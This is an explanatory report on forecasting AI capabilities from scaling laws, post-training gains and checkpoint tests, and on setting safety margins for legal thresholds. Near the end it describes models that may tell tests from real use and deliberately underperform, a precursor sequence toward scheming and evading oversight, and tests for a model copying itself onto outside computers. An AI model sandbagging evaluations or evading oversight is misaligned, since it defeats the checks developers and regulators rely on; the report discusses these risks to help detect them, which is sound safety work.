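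In 2025, Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tests from an earlier scaling experiment to see whether scores on each one followed a simple curve as loss fell. Only 18 (39%) did. On the other 28, scores jumped, got worse with scale, rose and then fell, varied too much to fit, or showed no trend. The researchers caution that better methods may overcome these difficulties. The 39% figure covers only one collection of models and tests, so it is not a general success rate.

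In December 2025, Krajewski and colleagues, who work at Apple, challenged the view that scores are unpredictable. They skipped the loss and fitted scores directly to computation, because errors in the two steps of the usual method add up. Their formula is

−log(Q) = B·C^(-b)

where *Q* is the share of correct answers and *B* and *b* are constants for each test. For multiple-choice tests, they rescale *Q* so that guessing counts as zero. As computation grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero and *Q* rises towards 100% along an S-shaped path.

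The team trained 130 models of up to 17 billion parameters. They fitted the formula to runs of up to 6×10^21 operations and used it to predict the scores of larger runs on 12 well-known tests. The average error was about 2 percentage points. It was 0.5 points on a set of science questions and 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. But the largest run they predicted used only 6.7 times as much computation as the largest run used for fitting. At that ratio, a developer planning a run of 10^26 operations would need a proxy run of about 1.5×10^25.

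Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, measured how forecasts worsen as the gap in training computation grows. They used Pythia, an open family of eight models whose training computation is known, and tried to predict the largest model's success at maths problems from versions trained with less computation. They measured success by "pass-at-k", the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, which matters when someone can try repeatedly and check the results. Forecasts for one or 100 attempts were reliable only if the largest model used to make them had at least about a hundredth of the target's training computation. Forecasts for 10,000 attempts required about a thirtieth.

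If the hundredfold limit holds for frontier models, cost is not a serious obstacle to a proxy run. A run with 1% of the computation costs roughly 1% as much, and it would take little more than a day on the chips that a developer will use for four months of pre-training. But the limit is uncertain. The target model used only about 2×10^22 operations, the researchers tested 128 problems from each of two maths collections, and they used checkpoints from partly finished runs instead of complete small runs.

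### When small models score zero

Even a proxy run at 1% of the planned computation may produce a model too weak to give a useful score. In the invented example, it would score 1.8%. Krajewski and colleagues left out runs that scored less than five points above chance because those scores were too erratic to fit. On a hard test, this rule can exclude all of a developer's proxy runs.

Fitting a curve to near-zero scores can produce almost any forecast. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) fitted an ordinary S-curve to the scores of the two smallest models in Qwen2.5, a family of open models, on a hard mathematics competition. The curve predicted that the largest model would score nearly 100%, but the model scored 12%.

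Their remedy is to make the test easier by degrees. They show the model the beginning of a correct solution, or the whole solution with some of the words hidden. A third technique mixes the model's predictions with those of a stronger "teacher" model that has seen the answer. Small models that fail the original test start to succeed when they get enough help. Scores rise smoothly as the hints increase, and more help has much the same effect as more computation. The researchers fit one formula to both:

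score = max(F, G + (T − G)·S(b₁·c + b₂·H + b₃))

Here *c* is the logarithm of the computation, *H* is the amount of help, and *S* is the standard S-curve, S(z) = 1/(1+e^(-z)). *G* and *T* are the lower and upper limits of the curve, *F* is the floor for models that cannot do the task, and the three *b*s are constants. Setting *H* to zero gives the forecast for the original test.

Van Adrichem and colleagues tested the teacher method on Delphi, using training runs of at most 10^20 operations to forecast the GSM8K score of the largest model, which used 1,000 times more computation. The model scored 25.9%, and their forecast was within 3 points. An ordinary scaling law's forecast was 13 points too low, and still 12 points too low when they added runs of up to 10^22 operations. Across Delphi and several families of post-trained models, on three sets of problems, hints cut the median forecast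 error from 21 points to 4.3.

This is the strongest evidence so far that forecasters can get past the zero-score problem, but it has important limits. On Delphi, the forecasts needed repeated runs that differed only in their random starting point. When most levels of computation had only one run, the average error grew from 3.3 points to 10.2. All the techniques need verified worked solutions, and the teacher method also needs a model that can already make good use of them. The main results leave out cases where every model in a family scored zero, which the researchers regard as trivial to predict. These cases matter to a regulator because a forecast can also be too high. The researchers did not test hints on safety evaluations, though they consider this a particularly worthwhile next step.

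### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because some studies compare models that share a recipe and others compare models that do not. The Apple and Delphi ladders each follow one recipe, so almost nothing but the amount of computation changes from run to run. Lourie, Hu and Cho found that scores on a test of common-sense questions rose and fell in one research group's models but followed a clean curve in another's. The groups had trained on some of the same data but differed in details such as the number of answer choices. Changing the test text used to measure loss could also reverse which of two training collections appeared to give better results for the same loss.

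A developer can predict a large run better than an outsider can, because it controls its own training recipe. But it may lose this advantage if it improves its data after finishing the small runs. *Small-Scale Experiments*, by Lourie and colleagues, concludes that models with equal loss have similar abilities only if they are trained on the same data.

Researchers outside AI companies have to work with models from different families. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, analysed about 7,000 sets of model results on six tests. For each amount of pre-training computation, they estimated a ceiling that 98% of models should score below, rather than predicting the score of one model. At 10^24 operations, the ceiling on hard maths problems was 54%. They then checked whether ceilings based on older models still held for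 models released in the following months. On four of the six tests, the share of new models below the ceiling stayed within two percentage points of 98%, but on maths, new models kept scoring above it.

So a regulator could use public results to estimate what a given amount of computation can achieve on some tests, but it would have to update the estimate for maths often. Zhang and colleagues compared old and new models only within the range of computation both groups had used, so their results do not show that the ceilings hold for runs larger than any so far.

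Averages also make forecasting look easier than it is. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) note in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that average loss can fall smoothly while scores on single tasks improve, level off or get worse. Similarly, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) note in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* that a clean overall trend across test texts can hide growing or shrinking gaps between kinds of text. A capability threshold usually concerns one narrow ability, so a low average forecasting error across a dozen tests is limited evidence that the forecast for that ability is accurate.

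Some results concern which of several models will be better, rather than how well each will score. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, gave models worked solutions and measured how closely their predictions followed each step. A combination of 80 such measures ranked 18 models on difficult reasoning tests with an average correlation of 0.81, where 1 is a perfect ranking, compared with 0.36 for ordinary loss. Similar measures taken from tiny models could rank 25 collections of training data for a model of a billion parameters, using about 10,000 times less computation than direct testing. This helps a developer choose its data, but a legal threshold depends on the level of capability, and a correct ranking does not show whether the best model will score 30% or 70%.

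Post-training is another source of error, because most of these ladders consist of base models. Zhang and colleagues found that base models were close to the ceiling on tests of knowledge but well below it on maths and on following instructions. In the hypothetical timeline, the model crosses the threshold six weeks into post-training, so a developer could forecast the loss at the end of pre-training perfectly and still fail to predict the crossing.

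## Can dangerous capabilities be forecast before the run?

Laws on dangerous AI concern abilities such as finding flaws in software or helping someone build a weapon. Forecasting these abilities from a base model's test scores requires estimating how post-training will change the model, how much it would improve if users let it reason at length before answering, and what it could do as an agent with tools. It also requires estimating how well the ability would work outside a test. Each of these estimates adds error to the forecast.

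Researchers have forecast benchmark scores a few months ahead with a typical error of eight to ten percentage points. But there seems to be no published case of a developer forecasting a dangerous ability before a training run and later comparing the forecast with the result.

### From a benchmark to a real task

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a rule for scoring the answers. Most use self-contained problems that a computer can mark. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* warns that recent models excel at this kind of problem, so their scores may be a poor guide to their performance on messier work.

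In a typical security exercise, the model is told that there is a flaw to find and gets immediate feedback on whether it has succeeded. A real attacker may be searching a system with no usable flaw while defenders watch for intruders. The gap between tests and real attacks is wider for biological weapons, because a written test can't show whether an amateur with a model's help could do the laboratory work. A benchmark can also understate the danger, because a person working with a model can correct its mistakes and try again.

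Some benchmarks are also faulty. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 repair problems from real software projects. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59% had tests that rejected correct solutions (The Decoder, *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*). That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved everything correctly might score only about 84%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which can raise their scores.

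### What post-training adds

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to measure these improvements. It estimates how much more training computation a model would have needed to reach the same score without the improvement. If the model would have needed five times as much, the "compute-equivalent gain" is 5.

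Davidson and colleagues estimated from other researchers' results that most of the techniques they surveyed improved performance as much as using more than 5 times the computation in training, and some as much as using more than 20 times. Fine-tuning for these techniques typically cost less than 1% of the original training. The gain depended heavily on the task. Training on human feedback was equivalent to more than 3,900 times the computation for following instructions, but gave no gain on many other language tests. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single estimate, and suggested a safety margin, which they called a "safety buffer".

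Epoch AI, a research organisation, later applied the same measure to reasoning models. Developers train these models, largely by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem in many written steps before answering. OpenAI's o1, the first such model, had a gain of about 9 over GPT-4o on a set of difficult science questions. Across several pairs of OpenAI and Anthropic models, the gains ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10. In the Anthropic models, roughly half the gain came from training and half from longer reasoning. These figures are uncertain, partly because Epoch AI had to guess which base model each reasoning model came from.

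In the invented example, a run of 10^25 operations gives a base model that scores 25%, below the legal threshold of 60%. If post-training improves the model as much as 10 times the computation would, the finished model scores 73%. Across Epoch AI's full range for that improvement, the score would be between 25% and 92%. A developer that had allowed a 20-point margin for errors in the loss would have left this model unprotected.

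The average gain also doesn't reliably predict the gain in any one ability. About 10% of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement from reasoning, and one Claude model gained four times as much on a mathematics test as on the science questions. Epoch AI finds it hard to say in advance how much a given benchmark will gain, but suspects that reasoning helps most where a computer can check the answers. If so, reasoning may improve a model's ability to find software flaws more than its ability to do weapons work, because a program can confirm that an attack on software succeeded.

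### New abilities, or rare ones made reliable?

How well a developer can foresee these gains depends on what reinforcement learning does to a model. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes a prominent view that reinforcement learning mainly turns rare successes into reliable ones. A base model that solves a problem in 1% of its attempts would look incapable on an ordinary test, but it would have a 63% chance of solving the problem at least once in 100 attempts. On this view, a developer can find the ability in the base model before post-training makes it reliable.

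Base models often catch up with their post-trained versions when both get many attempts at each problem. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) also found that models that solved more problems over many attempts before reinforcement learning generally solved more afterwards.

Other results suggest that reinforcement learning does more than this. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models on human chess games, fine-tuned them on sample lines of play, then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it also brought out correct moves that had been almost absent, and strengthened some wrong ones.

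*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared a 14-billion-parameter model's answers before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, using 16 answers to each question at each stage. About 13% of the later answers used an approach that did not appear in the 16 earlier answers to the same question. This is weak evidence of a new ability, because an approach that a model uses 1% of the time would be missing from 16 answers about 85% of the time.

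Forecasters can hardly tell a very rare ability from one that does not exist. If a model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, testers need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing a success, and they have to check every answer. A computer can check that many answers to chess puzzles, but nobody can check that many laboratory procedures.

### Can a base model's results predict the finished model?

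Encouragingly, Shen and colleagues also found in their chess experiments that a model's loss after pre-training predicted its puzzle score after a given amount of reinforcement learning. They tried 36 combinations of pre-training and reinforcement learning, with models of up to a billion parameters. Models pre-trained on more data also improved faster. A billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text showed a similar pattern.

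If this held for frontier models, a developer could forecast the loss from proxy runs and use it to predict the post-trained model's score directly. But the chess models were tiny and learned a single game, and every puzzle had one correct move at each step, which is not true of most dangerous tasks.

Ordinary test scores are a less dependable guide. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) compared how ten open base models ranked on several programming tests with how their post-trained versions ranked as agents on SWE-bench Verified. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order, and −1 the reverse order. The correlation was 0.83 for a test based on whole software projects and −0.39 for HumanEval, the set of short programming problems on which OpenAI successfully forecast GPT-4's average performance. Ten pairs are too few to estimate these correlations precisely, but they show that an accurate forecast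 of scores on the wrong test may be useless for predicting what an agent can do.

Improvements during post-training can also be misleading. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) reports that repeated fine-tuning on the same examples could raise a model's scores before reinforcement learning but sometimes lower its final performance. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) is more encouraging. It introduces a score for base models that broadly predicted how three of them would rank on health questions after reinforcement learning, though three models are a small test and the score predicts only their order.

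### Extending a reinforcement-learning run

Reinforcement learning has its own scaling laws. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve:

P(C) = P₀ + (P₁ − P₀) / (1 + (h/C)^s)

- *C* is the computation spent on reinforcement learning.
- *P(C)* is the share of problems that the model solves after that much training.
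- *P₀* is the share it solves at the start.
- *P₁* is the ceiling, which the model would approach with unlimited training.
- *h* is the computation at which it has made half of the total gain.
- *s* sets how steeply the curve rises.

Researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems for 100,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour). A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours closely matched the rest of the run. For a larger model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 hours predicted its progress up to 45,000. Estimates of the performance ceiling from three repeated runs agreed to within about two percentage points.

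These forecasts apply to a fixed model, data set and training method. In an earlier experiment, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. Some methods that led at first fell behind with more training. Khatri and colleagues also made their main forecasts for problems held out from the training collection, and left agents to future work.

Cheng and colleagues tested forecasts on other kinds of task. They fitted curves to the first 200 steps of training, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the computation. The forecasts worked well for mathematics but were less reliable for coding and planning. An S-curve and a formula with no upper limit often fitted the first 200 steps almost equally well, so the early results gave little sign of which to trust. When training continued, the scores of the model trained only on mathematics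 stayed closer to the unlimited formula. The scores of a model also trained on code levelled off, so the unlimited formula increasingly overestimated them.

Both studies extrapolated from a run that had already started. In the hypothetical timeline, a curve fitted at the start of post-training in May might give a few weeks' warning. In December, before pre-training, the developer has no such curve and would have to use one from an older model with a different training recipe. Even the same recipe can have different effects on different models. When Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen and Gemma, two families of open models, on the same mathematics problems, the two families' scores on many other tasks moved in opposite directions.

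### Why reasoning models weakened older forecasts

Pre-training once used 90 to 99% of all training computation, according to a joint article by Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter. Larger runs fairly consistently produced more capable models. A forecast that ignored post-training left out a small part of training, although post-training could still matter a great deal for particular tasks.

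The strongest version of o1 scored 77% on the science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. On hard school mathematics, the scores were 95% and 50%. Epoch AI estimates that the extra training probably used less than 10% of the computation of GPT-4o's pre-training, assuming that o1 was built on that model. Using the same amount of computation for more pre-training would have changed the scores very little, so a scaling law fitted to base models would have predicted almost none of the improvement.

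Outsiders often don't know how much computation developers use for reinforcement learning after pre-training. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used reinforcement learning to raise its R1-Zero model's score on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71%. Epoch AI estimates that this took about 20% as much computation as pre-training the base model, while Khatri and colleagues put it at 3.75%. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that computation for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training.

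Longer reasoning creates a separate problem because it improves a model's answers without changing its weights. In *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025) model reasoning as a search through a network of learned skills. Their theory reproduces cases in which longer reasoning makes it possible to do a task on which larger models had stopped improving. They conclude that pre-training loss alone may offer limited guidance as developers use more computation to produce answers.

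In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) gives the example of an ability that needs 10^26 operations of training when the model answers in one pass, but might need only 10^24 when it can reason longer or make repeated attempts. These figures are illustrative, but a hundredfold difference would easily move a model across a legal threshold based on training computation. The developer also can't know before training how much computation a user will spend on one task. A useful capability forecast would have to specify the computation budget per task, such as one answer, an hour of reasoning or 10,000 attempts.

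Regulators can still use training compute to help decide which runs to watch, because Epoch AI expects the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing in the models trained with the most compute.

### From a model to an agent

An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, keeps track of its work and lets it act repeatedly. A better scaffold can improve an agent as much as a new model can. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified with a simple scaffold, while the best public scaffold known to use the same model reached 62%. Outsiders can build such scaffolds after release, so even the developer's final test may understate what an agent can do.

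Developers have begun to test base models as agents before post-training. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) adapts existing scaffolds so that a base model can attempt whole tasks. *Before They Can Solve* places the base model partway through a task that a stronger model has already completed. These methods could be more informative than ordinary test scores, but before the planned run, a developer can apply them only to its proxy runs and earlier models.

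Pimpale and colleagues predicted a model's benchmark score from its release date alone. They used the date to predict the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two answers, and then used the rating to predict the score. They checked the method on 38 existing models and six question-and-answer tests, always predicting later models from earlier ones. For the leading models, the typical error was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 11.9 points when scores were predicted directly from training computation. The release date probably did better because it reflects improvements in algorithms as well as larger runs.

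In February 2025 they published forecasts for the best agents that would exist in January 2026. Cybench is a set of cybersecurity exercises.

| Benchmark | Simple scaffold | Best scaffold | When the best agents would reach 90% (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |

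On a third benchmark, RE-Bench, which covers AI research engineering, they expected agents to match experts around December 2026. The 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which is too wide for planning a safeguard. Their method also left out the effects of longer reasoning, and some of its checks covered only two months.

A regulator could make such forecasts without a developer's help because release dates and ratings are public. It could use them to estimate when the best agents may reach a certain score, and therefore when safeguards should be ready across the industry, but not whether a particular company's planned model will cross a threshold.

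### How past forecasts turned out

Recent forecasts of cyber ability have been too low. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete. It first estimated that this length doubled every 8 months, then within months revised the figure to 4.7. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the institute reported that newer models had exceeded both trends. Task length would grow nearly threefold in a year at the first rate and nearly sixfold at the second. A developer that planned a year's safeguards around the first estimate would therefore have prepared for tasks about half as long as the revised trend implied.

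Expert forecasts have also lagged behind actual progress. In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected a score of 14% on a hard coding test, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The institute concluded in 2026 that the median expert was probably underestimating progress substantially.

Other forecasts were too high. Pimpale and colleagues expected the best agents to reach 87% on SWE-bench Verified by January 2026, but Anthropic reported about 81% for Claude Opus 4.5, one of the leading models at the time. Faulty problems in the benchmark may account for much of the difference. The comparison is also rough, because results vary with the scaffold and who runs the test. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), a dated record of model scores, marks which SWE-bench results come from developers and which from independent testers.

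Developers also seem to have expected too much from larger pre-training runs. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) cites reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were disappointed with the models from their latest large runs, though some researchers disputed that pre-training was reaching a limit. Reasoning models kept improving on benchmarks in the same period. A forecast based on pre-training could therefore be too high for the base model and too low for the finished one.

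These examples are too few to show how often forecasts err in each direction, and people may be more likely to publicise a striking miss than an ordinary success. They do suggest that a developer should not assume the errors will cancel out, since the UK institute's cyber estimates were too low twice.

Developers' own forecasts would be the most relevant evidence, but the known examples are of limited use. OpenAI and Meta forecast how GPT-4 and Llama 3 would perform on ordinary benchmarks, and both companies published the forecast together with the result. Marin's advance forecast for Delphi covered only the loss. The forecast that led Anthropic to prepare ASL-3 concerned a dangerous ability, but it was too vague to check.

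## What can tests during training add?

Once a training run has started, the developer can test checkpoints of the model itself instead of relying on small proxies and older models. It can compare the results with its forecast and correct the forecast while it still has time to act. The developer still has to predict what the rest of the run will add, but this takes less extrapolation than predicting the whole run.

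### From a checkpoint to a decision

Saving a checkpoint takes very few resources. According to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA saved a checkpoint about every 25 billion tokens while training a model on 25 trillion tokens, for a total of roughly 1,000.

Scores from a single checkpoint are noisy and slightly understate the model's ability. For most of pre-training, the learning rate, which sets how far each step changes the weights, stays high, and scores vary from one checkpoint to the next. NVIDIA lowered it only in the last fifth of the run. To find out before then how good the model would be if training ended at a given checkpoint, a developer can copy that checkpoint and briefly train the copy with a falling learning rate. NVIDIA estimates that four such side runs would have used about 16% of its pre-training computation. Each of the two longer ones would occupy all the chips for about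 a week of a four-month run.

NVIDIA averaged the weights of recent checkpoints instead, which takes far less compute. While the learning rate was constant, the averaged models scored two to four points higher than the raw checkpoints across 12 benchmarks. The gap had almost closed by the end of the run.

The next step is brief post-training, because a base model often fails a test only because it doesn't follow the instructions. METR (2024) ran the same simple agent on 195 tasks with different versions of GPT-4. The base model succeeded on 5% of them, and a version with OpenAI's post-training succeeded on 30%. METR had spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, so more effort might have narrowed the gap. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) found that fine-tuning on school maths and general knowledge tasks brought out the ability in weaker models than a few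 examples in the prompt did. More fine-tuning data brought it out in even weaker models. Such fine-tuning takes little compute compared with the original training. Testers should leave out training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, since a refusal can look like inability.

Testers can then start with cheap tests and move on to expensive ones. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), which the company has since replaced, they could start with multiple-choice questions and run a thorough evaluation only if the model did well. In an example protocol for testing autonomous abilities, METR (2024) aimed for a full evaluation that a small team could complete in about a month for a few million dollars. That is a small part of the cost of a frontier model, but a month is a quarter of a four-month pre-training run, and the model keeps improving during the evaluation unless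 the developer pauses training.

Finally, the developer compares the result with its forecast. If the score is within the predicted range, training can continue. If it is higher, the developer has to revise the forecast and decide whether to test again sooner, strengthen its safeguards or pause. A surprisingly low score is also worth checking, because the brief post-training may have failed to bring out the ability.

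### Does the start of a run predict the rest?

In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict a model's test scores later in its training run. They used 144 runs of models with up to a billion parameters. The network predicts a range for each later score from the scores so far, the amount of computation between them, and the probabilities that the model gives to 256,000 tokens of text.

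The network used the first 20% of a run to predict the remaining scores on 66 tests, with an average error of 1.99 percentage points. The usual S-curve, which converts loss to a score, had an error of 3.56 points, even though the researchers gave it the true future loss. Most of the improvement came from using the run's own earlier scores. The network's 80% ranges contained 77.6% of the actual scores, so its uncertainty estimates were nearly right. It also picked the better of two training set-ups 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the S-curve.

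In the hypothetical timeline, the first 20% of pre-training is over by about 24 January. If the method worked on a frontier model, the developer could then forecast the base model's scores three months ahead.

The average error makes these results look better for a fast-rising ability than they are. On a standard set of ten of the tests, guessing each test's average score from earlier runs would have been wrong by only about 5.5 points, so the scores varied little. The error on one set of yes-or-no questions was 5.3 points. Hu and colleagues tested the network on models of up to 12 billion parameters, but only on tasks with a fixed choice of answers, and their forecasts stop at the end of pre-training.

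There is less evidence about what happens after that point. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *MaP*, trained 12 small models in different ways, gave them all the same fine-tuning, and compared their rankings before and after. When each model had one attempt per problem, the order reversed in half of the 66 pairs, so the earlier ranking predicted the later order no better than chance. When each model had 16 attempts and a problem counted as solved if any attempt succeeded, the order reversed in 15 pairs.

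Repeated attempts also made progress within a run easier to see. In the largest model Wang and colleagues studied, the later of two checkpoints scored higher about 83% of the time on maths and programming. With 16 attempts and the average of the last five checkpoints, this rose to about 90%. The extra attempts required computation almost in proportion to their number.

No developer seems to have published checkpoint scores for a dangerous ability alongside the finished model's scores. NVIDIA's record of a large run includes only ordinary benchmarks and stops at the end of pre-training. Wang and colleagues' comparison does cover fine-tuning, but it used tiny models and shows only how they ranked. A developer therefore has little public evidence for how much to add to a checkpoint's score, and has to include a safety margin for the uncertainty.

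### How wide should the safety margin be?

Developers often express this margin in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms and data. In 2023, Anthropic proposed tracking effective compute through measures such as the loss. Suppose a developer's old training recipe needed 10^25 operations to reach a loss of 1.68, and a new recipe needs only 3×10^24. The new model's effective compute is then 10^25, because the old recipe would have needed that many operations to reach the same loss.

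The alarm is the test result at which the developer must act. It has to come early enough to cover growth before the next test and gains from later post-training:

alarm level = *D* / (*r* × *g*)

- *D* is the effective compute at which the developer expects a finished model to be dangerous.
- *r* is how many times effective compute grows between one test and the next.
- *g* is the remaining gain from post-training, expressed as a multiple of effective compute.

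In the worst case, a checkpoint passes a test just below the alarm level. Its level then rises by a factor of *r* before the next test, and post-training later multiplies the result by *g*. If tests come at every fourfold rise and post-training multiplies the level by five, the alarm level must be one-twentieth of the dangerous level.

| Later gain from post-training | Test at every 2-fold rise | Test at every 4-fold rise | Test at every 10-fold rise |
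|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/10 |
| 5-fold | 1/10 | 1/20 | 1/50 |
| 10-fold | 1/20 | 1/40 | 1/100 |
| 20-fold | 1/40 | 1/80 | 1/200 |
| 100-fold | 1/200 | 1/400 | 1/1,000 |

Testing at every twofold rise instead of every fourfold one halves the margin but roughly doubles the number of tests. Even with constant testing, the margin would have to cover the full gain from post-training. The developer can reduce that part by giving checkpoints better post-training before it tests them. If brief post-training already delivers a factor of 2.5 out of a fivefold gain, only a factor of two remains. With tests at every fourfold rise, the alarm can then move from one-twentieth to one-eighth.

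In the invented scaling example, the legal threshold of 60% corresponds to about 5×10^25 operations, so the alarm level is one-twentieth of that, or 2.5×10^24. A developer planning a run of 10^25 operations from January through April would reach the alarm level a quarter of the way through, at the end of January. If it tested the model that day and the model crossed the threshold in mid-June, as in the hypothetical timeline, it would have four and a half months' warning. That is longer than the roughly three months Anthropic needed to introduce its ASL-3 protections, but shorter than the six months the SL5 Task Force has set as its target for switching to the highest security level.

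The warning could also be much shorter. If the developer tested just before the end of January and the model passed, the next fourfold rise would not end until late April, only about six weeks before the crossing. The formula limits how strong the finished model can become before a test triggers a warning, but it does not guarantee any minimum warning time. A developer whose safeguards take a long time to put in place therefore also needs tests at fixed dates.

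A slow test requires an even wider margin. If a month-long evaluation starts at the end of January and training continues, the run's computation doubles before the result arrives, so the developer has to lower the alarm level to one-fortieth or pause the run. Anthropic's 2023 margin was a factor of six with tests at every fourfold rise, which left only a factor of 1.5 for everything else. The company planned to fine-tune checkpoints before testing them, which reduced what the margin had to cover, but even a twofold gain from later post-training would have exceeded the remaining factor of 1.5.

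*D* is also an estimate. If the true dangerous level is a third of what the developer assumed, the alarm is three times too high, however often the developer tests. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, notes that some margins are set as a number of months, which is easier to plan around but depends on a forecast of the rate of progress. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises a company framework for giving too little detail on how the company made sure its margin was wide enough. The same framework allows the company to test more often or move the alarm if progress makes the margin inadequate. That flexibility is sensible, but outsiders can't check a margin without the figures behind it.

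### Tests for precursor abilities

A wide margin can put the alarm at a level too low for the main test to detect. At one-twentieth of the dangerous level, the base model in the invented example would score about 6%. At one four-hundredth, it would score about 0.05%, which is practically indistinguishable from zero, so testers would need to measure something that appears earlier.

A precursor ability is a simpler skill that a model needs before it can do something dangerous. Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, borrow the idea from nuclear safety, where engineers break an accident down into a sequence of events. In their example, a thief who wants to rob a vault must be able to open locks, which requires skill with tools, which in turn requires good hand-eye coordination. A tester who tracks these skills as they develop can warn others long before the robbery.

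Anthropic planned tests of this kind for a model's ability to copy itself and survive on outside computers. It chose simpler tasks that an expert could complete in two to eight hours. The model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, and passing half of the tasks set off the alarm. Anthropic deliberately made the alarm easy to trigger. A model that succeeded in only 7% of its attempts at a task would pass that task about half the time.

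The method assumes that the precursor skill is necessary and appears early enough to be useful. If a model lacks a necessary precursor, testers can conclude that it also lacks the dangerous ability. They can't conclude that a model has the ability because it has every precursor on the list, since it may still fail to combine them.

A mistaken list of precursors is more dangerous than a false alarm, because a model could be dangerous without having every skill on the list. For example, a model that can't plan an attack could still be dangerous when used by a person who can, or with software that supplies the missing skill. A precursor also gives no extra warning if it and the dangerous ability both appear between the same two tests.

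Pistillo and Stix offer an illustrative sequence of precursors to scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. The sequence runs from reasoning about oneself to evading strong oversight, and nobody appears to have shown that models acquire the skills in that order. Researchers could check the order for harmless abilities with little compute by testing saved checkpoints from past training runs.

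Precursor tests also go out of date, because once every new model has a precursor, the developer learns nothing about the next run by testing for it. In its 2024 protocol, for example, METR suggested that a model scoring below one hour on its task-length scale could safely grow fourfold. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 60 minutes on METR's later, differently calculated measure, and newer models score far higher.

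### What checkpoint tests can miss

Brief post-training may leave out much of what the finished model will gain. METR's 2024 experiments were fairly reassuring. After OpenAI's post-training, METR improved the agent's prompts and tools and added a second model that picked the best of eight actions at each step. These changes raised the success rate only from 30% to 38%, a difference that could have been chance. But METR did not have full access to the model, and the experiments came before reasoning models, which gain much more from long reinforcement learning. A developer can't reproduce that training in a few days on a checkpoint.

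Late changes to the training data can also affect a model's capabilities. NVIDIA switched to higher-quality data for the last 20% of pre-training, so anyone forecasting from the early part of the run would have had to anticipate the change. In an experiment on a smaller model, NVIDIA repeated the last 0.4% of pre-training with some added programming exercises, and scores on three coding tests rose by one or two points. These gains on broad tests are small, but a developer could also add material late that improves one narrow and dangerous skill.

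Testing has to continue through post-training. Large gains can come from little computation at this stage, so the amount of computation used is a poor guide to when to test next. According to Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company re-tested its most capable model every three months to account for such improvements. In the hypothetical timeline, post-training lasts three months, so testing at that interval, on 1 May and 1 August, would detect the mid-June crossing about six weeks late.

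The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A model that deliberately performed badly could pass at every checkpoint, and more frequent testing would only produce more false reassurance. In Pistillo and Stix's sequence, reasoning about oversight comes before lying about capabilities, so testers could look for the earlier skill and trust low scores less once it appears. The developer would also have reason to suspect later scores if a dangerous ability had risen steadily across older checkpoints and then stalled while related abilities kept improving. This check would fail if the model could recognise tests before the dangerous ability first appeared.

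## What do laws and bills require before and during training?

Lawmakers have mostly avoided relying on capability forecasts. Where a law applies during training, the usual trigger is the amount of computation the developer plans to use, because the developer knows this before training starts. There are two main exceptions. A European code of practice requires developers to estimate when their models will reach new levels of risk. Early drafts of a California bill would have exempted developers from most duties if they could show in advance that a model would be harmless.

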